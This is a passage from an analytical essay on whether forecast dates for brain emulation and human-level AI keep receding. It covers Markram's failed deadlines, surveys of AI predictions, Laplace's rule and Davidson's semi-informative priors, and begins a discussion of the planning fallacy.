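The first of these forecasts, from a lecture reported in Boston University's *Mind over matter*, was the most cautious. Markram's team then took less than two years to simulate a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. When Lehrer visited for *Out of the Blue* (2008), Markram thought the remaining task was to "scale it up" and that computers were the only obstacle. He expected to simulate a complete rat brain within two years. In 2015 his team published a model that still covered only a piece of rat cortex.

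The 2009 version made headlines, including the BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. From 2008 to 2013 the date slipped by about five years, so the promised brain stayed ten years away. By 2021 it had slipped another 27 years, according to *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021), a critical history by a neuroscientist who belonged to Markram's next project.

A rival, Dharmendra Modha of IBM, also named 2019, but for a much easier goal. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010) explains that Modha's model neurons had only a cell body and simplified spikes, while Markram's had branches and ion channels. When Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, Markram called it a hoax. Without an agreed level of detail, even an existing simulation could count as a "brain simulation". In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich had run a network with 10^11 neurons, about as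 many as a human brain, on 27 processors. It took 50 days to simulate one second, and the program generated the connections as it ran.

Markram's 2013–14 forecast was for the Human Brain Project, which he founded with European Union backing. It launched in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion, and one of its main stated aims was to build tools for studying the brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that more than 150 scientists signed a letter in 2014 protesting the project's management and direction, and that in 2015 its board dissolved the three-person committee through which Markram had led the project.

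When the project ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million and had not simulated a human brain. It had produced three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, with around 5 million neurons. Its researchers had also begun testing personalised brain models in 356 people with epilepsy, to help surgeons find where seizures start. EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and simulation, has outlasted the project. The European Commission's independent reviewers judged the project very positively, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The project could earn that verdict by doing useful neuroscience, even though its founder's forecast of a simulated brain failed.

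The milestone had also changed well before the deadline. In 2011 Markram told *Science* that his team was building "a facility to build brain models", and that the result would be far more boring than the public hoped. The Lausanne team's closing statement, Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, lists algorithms and software for modelling brains among the project's achievements. Anyone scoring the 2009 promise has to use its original wording, and by that wording the promise failed.

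It is hard to know how far Markram's dates reflected what he privately expected. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Ten-year promises made while seeking money are poor evidence of what neuroscientists in general believed.

### Has anyone asked twice?

A repeated survey would be better evidence, but the early polls asked about related events rather than emulation itself. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of 89 people, 49% thought within fifty years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, including 18% who said within ten years or already. On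 another question, only 19% of 123 people expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years, while 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom wanted their 2012–13 survey to be comparable with earlier polls, but they did not repeat either question. They did ask which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Among respondents from AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the highly cited AI authors did, which suggests that a poll's result could depend heavily on whom it samples. The 2006 answers therefore can't show whether opinion moved.

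More recent forecasts are too vague to show whether the expected date has slipped. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the 2025 report, puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". That could mean 2045, in line with Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century", or 2065.

This record is too short to call the slip systematic. Markram's deadlines slipped, but they were one man's forecasts for closely linked projects, and he made the three ten-year promises over about five years. Most of the roadmap's dates are still in the future. There have also been few forecasters to compare, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Their forecast for animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, will be a better test. They think faithful emulation of those brains is increasingly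 plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

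## Did predicted dates for human-level AI keep receding?

Far more people have predicted human-level AI than brain emulation. The usual story is that the founders of the field promised human-level AI within twenty years, and their successors have been promising it within twenty years ever since. Whether this is true depends on what the founders actually predicted and whether other researchers agreed with them.

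### What the pioneers predicted

Later writers often quote the early predictions loosely, so Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to the original publications and read them in context. The table follows the original wording, except for Alan Turing's forecast, which comes from a paraphrase in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
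| Turing, 1950 | A 30% pass rate on the Turing test | 2000 |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | Within "our lifetime" |
| Good, 1962 | Machines improve themselves and take over science's hardest problems | 1978 |
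| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so the 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |

All of these dates have passed, including the end of Minsky's lifetime in 2016, and none of the dated predictions came true on time. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late. Minsky's 1961 remark is hard to score because he used the word "may".

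Simon's 1960 prediction is among the most quoted, and it seems about as bold as it sounds, at least about what machines would be able to do. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI. Simon did go on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services and manual work in rough surroundings. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people could have it even if machines were able to do every job, and Simon stated the technological claim separately from the economic one.

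Another famous prediction probably should not count. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained factual errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could roam the moon for months. Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years". However, the earliest similar remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. Moravec also recalled that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

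Among the pioneers, Good is the clearest case of someone whose predicted date receded. Between 1962 and 1970 his central guess moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

### Ninety-five predictions

To look beyond the famous names, two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI. Many gave no date, including philosophical arguments that AI is impossible, but 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year by the following rules:

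- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a survey of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something less or more than human-level AI, he used it unchanged, since the database had about as many of one kind as the other.

Interpreting vague phrases required judgement. AI Impacts notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the midpoint rule could date "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

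The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, more than in any other range. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions in that range, and called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer it.

Predicted dates recede when people speaking decades apart expect AI to be about the same number of years away. A cluster of predictions at twenty years does not show this. If all 95 people had spoken in 2010, the cluster would only mean that many of them expected AI around 2030. The actual predictions were more spread out, but most came from the two decades before the study.

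Armstrong and Sotala looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI funding and interest of the 1980s and 1990s. The number of years from forecast to predicted date had much the same spread among these as in the full set, which suggested that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is wrong because short predictions fail sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all of the 1980 predictions have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions and only a sixth are thirty-year ones, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. Failed predictions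 should therefore look shorter than the full set. If they look the same, the newer predictions must be shorter than the old ones were.

With only 15 failures, it is better to compare old and new predictions directly. AI Impacts did this after removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years from the database, and adding some missing predictions, which left 65. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and how many years away it put human-level AI was 0.13. If everyone had agreed on one fixed date, that distance would have shrunk by a year every year and the correlation would have been −1. We would expect a correlation near zero if distances stayed about the same, which means that the predicted dates receded.

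Predictions made before and after 2000 also placed human-level AI a similar number of years away. But all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64.

AI Impacts split the predictions by type of forecaster. The median date given by AI researchers moved from 1988, in predictions made before 2000, to 2051 in later ones, while the median for futurists moved from 2031 to 2030. Each group had only six to sixteen people, and the AI researchers in the pre-2000 group mostly made their predictions very early. Still, the futurists' median did not recede, and Kurzweil's prediction, which stayed at 2029, fits that pattern.

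### Do predictors place AI just before their own deaths?

One proposed explanation for receding dates is that people expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The field's predicted date could then recede even if each person never changed their prediction, because younger people would replace older ones.

The idea goes back to a 1993 talk by MIT researcher Pattie Maes. She collected public predictions of when people could upload their minds into computers and found that they matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but she did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, and searched anew for predictions of the singularity, the upheaval that superhuman AI might bring. About half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes, assuming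 they lived to be 100. This result is much weaker than Maes's because it also counts people who expected the singularity when they were only 50.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. Some of the 12 are probably coincidences, since a person in late middle age who says "twenty or thirty years" is naming a date close to their own expected death.

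AI Impacts also tested the claim by comparing predictors' ages with how far off they put AI. If the claim were true, a thirty-year-old would put AI about thirty years further off than a sixty-year-old would, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts suggests in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that the pattern might still hold for mind uploading, since uploading could directly save the predictor's life and human-level AI might not. Nobody can check Maes's original result, so this remains a guess.

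### The mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public version of the database had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how people had arrived at their dates. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts.

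As a result, an expert who offered a model or an argument could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted experts could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups of people. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

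| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions clearly differ, so the data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference, though they don't show that the experts are more accurate. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", but warned that the data were very sparse. The tendency is slight among mainstream AI researchers, since almost as many of them expected to wait more than 75 years. The cluster also looks looser than before, because the overall share is still 36% but now covers a fifteen-year window instead of a ten-year one.

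The wide disagreement and the negative result on predictors' deaths still hold, since neither depended on the faulty column. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports weak evidence that people tend to predict human-level AI about twenty years ahead, and little evidence that a bias causes this. Forecasters can also reasonably keep predicting the same distance after years without a breakthrough, so even a tight cluster around one distance would not prove bias.

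### Is AI always thirty years away?

Another version of the joke, called Platt's law, uses thirty years. It comes from an aside in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, then acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

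Platt's remark, as Vinge reported it, was about enthusiasts. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky stated it as a law covering any AI forecast and used it against a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy whose median date was about 2050. Yudkowsky also suspected that Vinge chose thirty years as a joke at his own expense.

Support for Platt's law in the AI Impacts dataset depends on how a few predictions of very distant dates are treated. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Matthew Barnett drew a line for the law through a chart of the dataset, and it seemed to fit well. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, objected that people judging by eye were ignoring the outliers. Barnett ran a regression on all the points and agreed that the result did not look great for the law, since the trend implied a wait of more than thirty years by 2020. When he dropped predictions of dates after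 2100, the fit became tolerable, with a median wait of 25 years.

Barnett admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary, and it also favours the law. Armstrong (2012) reports in *AI timeline predictions* that before the 1990s nobody in the original database predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Dropping the very late dates therefore removes only recent predictions, which flattens the trend. But including them may exaggerate the trend. Armstrong explains that early pessimists tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to plot, while later pessimists were more likely to say "in a century or two". That change alone could lengthen the average predicted wait, without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

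Astral Codex Ten considers a weaker version of the law, in which the average predicted date moves about one year later each year. This seems roughly right between 1960 and 2020 but is not obvious after 1980. Some of the examples are also questionable. Moravec's "2010", for instance, was a date for a supercomputer.

### What did everyone else expect?

Not everyone shared the early optimism. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that optimists were more motivated to publish one.

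Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The search for published predictions found only three by individuals for the years between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's, so researchers did not keep promising AI in twenty years.

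The later predictions come from a small number of sources. Of the 65 in the cleaned database, 18 are by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 come from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser saw this lack of variety as another reason not to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the predictions.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the answers of computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in or near machine intelligence. It is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* puts the number polled at 67. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, while the third and largest group has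 not been proved wrong.

Armstrong's rules treated all the survey's respondents as one prediction, but the database counted them as two because it included the same survey again under other names. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that 63 people answered the question, while the database had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Even if all eleven had been for twenty years or less, counting every person equally would leave the median between 20 and 50 years.

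Researchers in 1972 may have had reasons to sound cautious. That June, Michie and nine others met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and some participants said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. The same worry could have led survey respondents to give longer timelines, though they had less reason to do so if Michie was going to publish only the totals.

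Nobody seems to have asked a similar question again until 2005. The table compares Michie's survey with some of the later ones listed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online reading guide.

| Survey | Median date | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | About 2014 to 2022 | 42 to 50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | After 2056, or never | More than 50 |
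| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050, depending on the group | 27 to 38 |

The median in Michie's survey can only be given as a range because respondents had few options. Grace puts it at 50 years, but notes that respondents who expected 35 years may have had to round up. If the middle group's true expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42.

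The 2005 and 2006 polls probably included many people who were not AI experts. Without those polls, the predicted wait for human-level AI falls from 42–50 years in 1972 to 27–39 years in the later surveys. In the roughly forty years between Michie's survey and Müller and Bostrom's, the median predicted date moved 18 to 36 years later, or about 0.5 to 0.9 years per year, so the expected wait shrank.

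This comparison also has problems. Michie asked about adult human intelligence, while Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed different kinds of people, including participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and in AGI conferences. AGI researchers tend to give early dates, so a group more like Michie's might have given a later date.

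It is therefore fairly likely that predicted dates receded across the field between the 1970s and the early 2010s. The evidence that they receded by a full year every year, as people joke, is much weaker. It consists of public statements from a handful of optimists at the start of the period and a narrow circle of futurists and interviewees at the end, with almost nothing in between. Good and Moravec pushed their own dates back, but the database contains few other people who predicted more than once, so it can't show whether most researchers ever changed their minds.

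## How far should a date move just because nothing has happened?

Some of the slip in predicted dates after 1972 was unavoidable. Anyone who thought in 1972 that human-level AI might arrive in the 1980s had to give up that possibility by 1990. Ruling out those years moves a forecaster's median date later, even if they have learned nothing else.

### Ruling out the empty years

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance a forecaster originally gave to arrival by date *x*, and let *t* be today, with the milestone still not reached. The years up to *t* held a share *F*(*t*) of the probability, which is now gone. The forecaster scales up the remaining years, all by the same factor, until they add up to 100%. The new median *m* is the date that splits the remaining probability in half:

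*F*(*m*) = *F*(*t*) + (1 − *F*(*t*)) / 2 = (1 + *F*(*t*)) / 2

If *F*(*t*) is above zero, *F*(*m*) is above one half, so the new median is later than the old one. The forecaster described earlier gives, in January 2027, a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and 65% by the end of 2032, with a median in the middle of 2031. If 2029 ends without an arrival, the new median is the end of 2032, when the original forecast reaches 65%. The median has moved a year and a half later in three years, so the median wait has shrunk from four and a half years to three.

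How fast the median moves later depends on the shape of the forecast. Differentiating the formula gives a rate of *f*(*t*) / (2*f*(*m*)) years per year, where *f* is the original probability per year. A forecaster who thought arrival almost impossible in the year just past should therefore hardly move the date.

The simplest distribution is uniform. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the milestone will arrive within 40 years and thinks every year is equally likely, so the median is year 20. After ten years without the milestone, *F*(*t*) is 0.25, so *F*(*m*) is 0.625 and the new median is year 25. The wait until the median has fallen from 20 years to 15. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the coming year given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet, has risen from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30.

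Another forecaster might think the hazard rate is the same every year, *h*. The chance of still waiting after *x* years is then (1 − *h*)^*x*, and the median is the *x* at which this equals one half. A 30-year median requires *h* = 1 − 2^(−1/30), or about 2.3% a year. Ten years without success leave the odds for the next thirty unchanged, so the forecaster can keep saying "thirty years" without contradiction.

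Most forecasters don't know the hazard rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance *p* of success, and starting with every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the rule for an unbroken run of successes, and the same steps work for failures. After *n* failures, the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, and its average is 1 / (*n* + 2), which is the chance of success next year. The chance that the next *k* years all fail is

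(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

This equals one half when *k* = *n* + 1, so the median wait grows with the time already waited. It is 11 years after ten empty years and 65 years after sixty-four.

| Forecast | Median at the start | After 10 empty years | After 20 empty years | Slip per empty year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 40 years | Year 20 | Year 25 | Year 30 | Half a year |
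| Constant hazard of 2.3% | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | One year |
| Laplace's rule | Year 1 | Year 21 | Year 41 | Two years |

Forecast dates slipped by 0.5 to 0.9 years per year between the 1972 and 2012–13 surveys. This rate lies between the values in the first two rows, so the passing of time could account for all of the slip, though the surveys are hard to compare.

All three forecasters are sure that the milestone will arrive eventually. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies searches that may fail. In its example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. As the searcher opens empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67% after four drawers and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%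 and then 33%. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI an 80% chance of arriving, spread evenly over eight decades, would have no median date once more than six decades had passed without it, because the chance of it ever arriving would have fallen below 50%.

None of the 61 students in the main experiment got the numbers right, and only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance per drawer rises. About two thirds of the answers kept one of the two chances fixed. Forecasters who reason this way would move their dates by the wrong amount, and might not move them at all.

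### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule uses only the number of successes and failures. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81/82.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) put some background knowledge back into Laplace's rule and applied it to AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. With 64 failed years by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance (1 − 65/81) of AGI by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research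 and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, rising to 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year.

Davidson's main repair is to lower the **first-trial probability**, the chance that the first trial succeeds. If this is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. To choose *N*, Davidson looked at other kinds of project. Eleven successful scientific and technological efforts had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for failed efforts, which the list left out, Davidson thought a 25% chance of success within 100 years was conservative, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. Mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson called all of these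 arguments fairly weak and preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Without updating on the 64 years of failure between 1956 and 2020, it would be 5.2%. The failures lower the estimate only slightly because anyone who expected the problem to take centuries isn't surprised when the first decades produce nothing. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been trying for a long time. A very low estimate has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard. The median date moves much more than the near-term odds, from about 2255 when calculated in 1956 to about 2383 when calculated in 2020.

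The estimate also depends on the number of virtual successes, which are imaginary successes treated as if they had been observed before the real trials began. The more there are, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought values between a half and one gave the most reasonable updates. An infinite number would keep the yearly chance the same even after 10,000 years of failure, which Davidson considered unreasonable.

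The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mainly used 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, but also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would cut the chance to 0.22% if every year counted equally. But technology changed so slowly in ancient times that those years should count for less. Weighting each year by economic growth leaves about 220 trials before 1956 and gives a 4% chance.

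The **trial definition** makes more difference. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives the 1960s and the 2020s equal weight, though AI research involved far more people and computers in the 2020s. Davidson's alternatives count a trial each time total researcher-years, or the computing used to develop the largest AI system so far, grows by 1%. The number of published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the total number of US researchers, and computing was growing faster than both. Many more trials therefore fit into the years before 2036 under these definitions.

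| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are chances of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson combined the three definitions with equal starting weights and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2020. This gave an 8% chance by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Even his high-end estimate gives only 35% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100. These overall figures don't match Sarma and colleagues' description of the framework's central estimates as running from the middle of this century to as early as the 2030s.

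A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson's method partly avoids this problem. One can first choose the chance of success over, say, twenty years and then divide those years into trials, and the length of the trials has almost no effect on the result. But one still has to choose the twenty-year probability, and Davidson admits that this choice is highly subjective.

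A more serious limitation is that the framework excludes, by design, what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. This matters more now than in 2021 because the systems have improved so much. Sarma and colleagues value the framework as an independent check on more detailed models, which may all share the same errors.

### What should have no expected direction

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event is a martingale. Let *A* be the event that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and let *E* be some piece of news that may or may not come. Then

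*P*(*A*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*A* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*A* | not *E*)

The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's two possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, and it equals the forecaster's current probability. The same argument works for any number of possible news items.

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed, because the devil must have detained her. A forecaster who would lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 after either good or bad news makes the same mistake, and should have lowered it already.

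The rule allows large changes in a forecast, as long as the expected change is zero. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives the example of asking an infallible oracle whether AGI will arrive within twenty years. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% should expect an 80% chance that the answer moves their estimate to 0% and a 20% chance that it moves it to 100%, which still averages to 20%.

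Waiting for AGI works in much the same way. The estimate usually falls a little, but it has a small chance of rising a lot. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if AGI hasn't arrived by 2025. For these figures to be consistent, the chance of arrival by 2025 must have been about 3.6%. Arrival would have raised the estimate to 100%, so the average is 0.036 × 100% + 0.964 × 4.6%, which is about 8%, the original estimate.

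The mean arrival date is also a martingale, provided that it is finite and we count the worlds where the event has already happened. In the uniform example the mean is year 20. By year 10 there is a one in four chance that the milestone has arrived, on average in year 5. There is a three in four chance that it hasn't, and then the mean is year 25. Since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25 = 20, the expected date hasn't moved. (Under Laplace's rule, or if AGI may never arrive, the mean is infinite and this test is no use.)

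However, nobody forecasts the arrival of something that already exists. We see new forecasts only if the technology hasn't arrived, and then the median moves from year 20 to year 25. Unless evidence for an earlier arrival outweighs the effect of time passing, we should expect the median in such cases to move later and the chance of arrival by a fixed year to fall.

### Does "always 30 years away" mean forecasters ignore evidence?

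A long wait for human-level AI is much stronger evidence against a high hazard (the chance that it arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already) than against a low one. A constant hazard of 2.3% implies a median arrival date that is always thirty years away, so Platt's law, the joke that AI is always thirty years away, need not mean that forecasters never learn from failure. At that hazard, the chance of seeing no human-level AI in the seventy years from 1956 to 2026 is about 20%, which is too high to rule the hazard out. For a constant twenty-year median, which implies a hazard of 3.4%, the chance is about 9%. The online edition of Falk and colleagues quotes a similar calculation by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who imagined a coin toss each year to decide whether AI arrives. If the chance of success were 10% a year, 56 years of failure would have a probability of only 0.3%, but if it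 were 1%, failure would be the expected result.

A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance that human-level AI arrives should lower their estimate of it as years pass without arrival. Suppose someone in 1956 thinks yearly chances of 2.3% and 0.5% are equally likely. After seventy years without arrival, the probability of the higher figure has fallen to about 22%, and the expected chance of arrival in the next year has fallen from 1.4% to 0.9%. With no other evidence, this forecaster should now expect a longer wait than in 1956.

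Visible progress has the opposite effect, because it should raise the hazard and shorten the wait. If the forecast date stays the same number of years away, the two effects may have cancelled out. For example, if every researcher-year is a trial under Laplace's rule, the median is roughly the date at which the total number of researcher-years has doubled. In a field whose total doubles every thirty years, a forecaster using this rule would always say "thirty years", despite learning from every failure. Davidson rejects this way of counting trials because it ignores diminishing returns to research. It would also leave next year's chance of success no lower after a thousand years of growing effort. So the forecaster may be using a poor model, but isn't ignoring evidence.

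If forecasts keep putting a milestone the same number of years away, that alone doesn't show that the forecasters failed to update properly. The forecasts must concern the same milestone and come from the same people, or at least from comparable groups. It also matters how much probability the forecasters gave to the years that have passed. And there must have been news that should have changed the distance, such as progress clearly faster or slower than they expected, because the original forecast already accounts for progress at the expected rate.

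Suppose a forecaster thinks that ten breakthroughs remain and that each will take three years. Nine years later, researchers have made three of them, as expected. If the forecaster still predicts a thirty-year wait, they must now expect more work or slower progress than they did at the start. That could be reasonable if researchers have discovered three unforeseen problems. If the forecaster can't point to any such discovery, the unchanged forecast is good evidence of an error.

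The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians shows why it is hard to interpret how far a date moved without knowing more about the forecast. His median wait fell from about 52 years in 2018 to between four and five at the end of 2022, so he was plainly responding to something other than the passage of time. In January 2026 the wait was still about five years, which put his median at the end of 2030. If at the end of 2022 he had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, three years without it would have been enough to move his median to the 65% point of his old forecast. We can't tell whether that point was as late as the end of 2030, because the record gives only his medians and not the rest of his odds.

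## Which errors and selection effects cause drift?

A forecaster's predicted date can slip for years even if they make no mistakes. But some forecasters repeat the same mistake at every revision, and the resulting pattern of drift depends partly on whether the mistake makes dates too early or too late.

### Errors that make dates too early

The best-studied of these errors is the planning fallacy, in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in an honours thesis that was nearly finished. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had thought most likely. When asked to assume that everything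 went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave.

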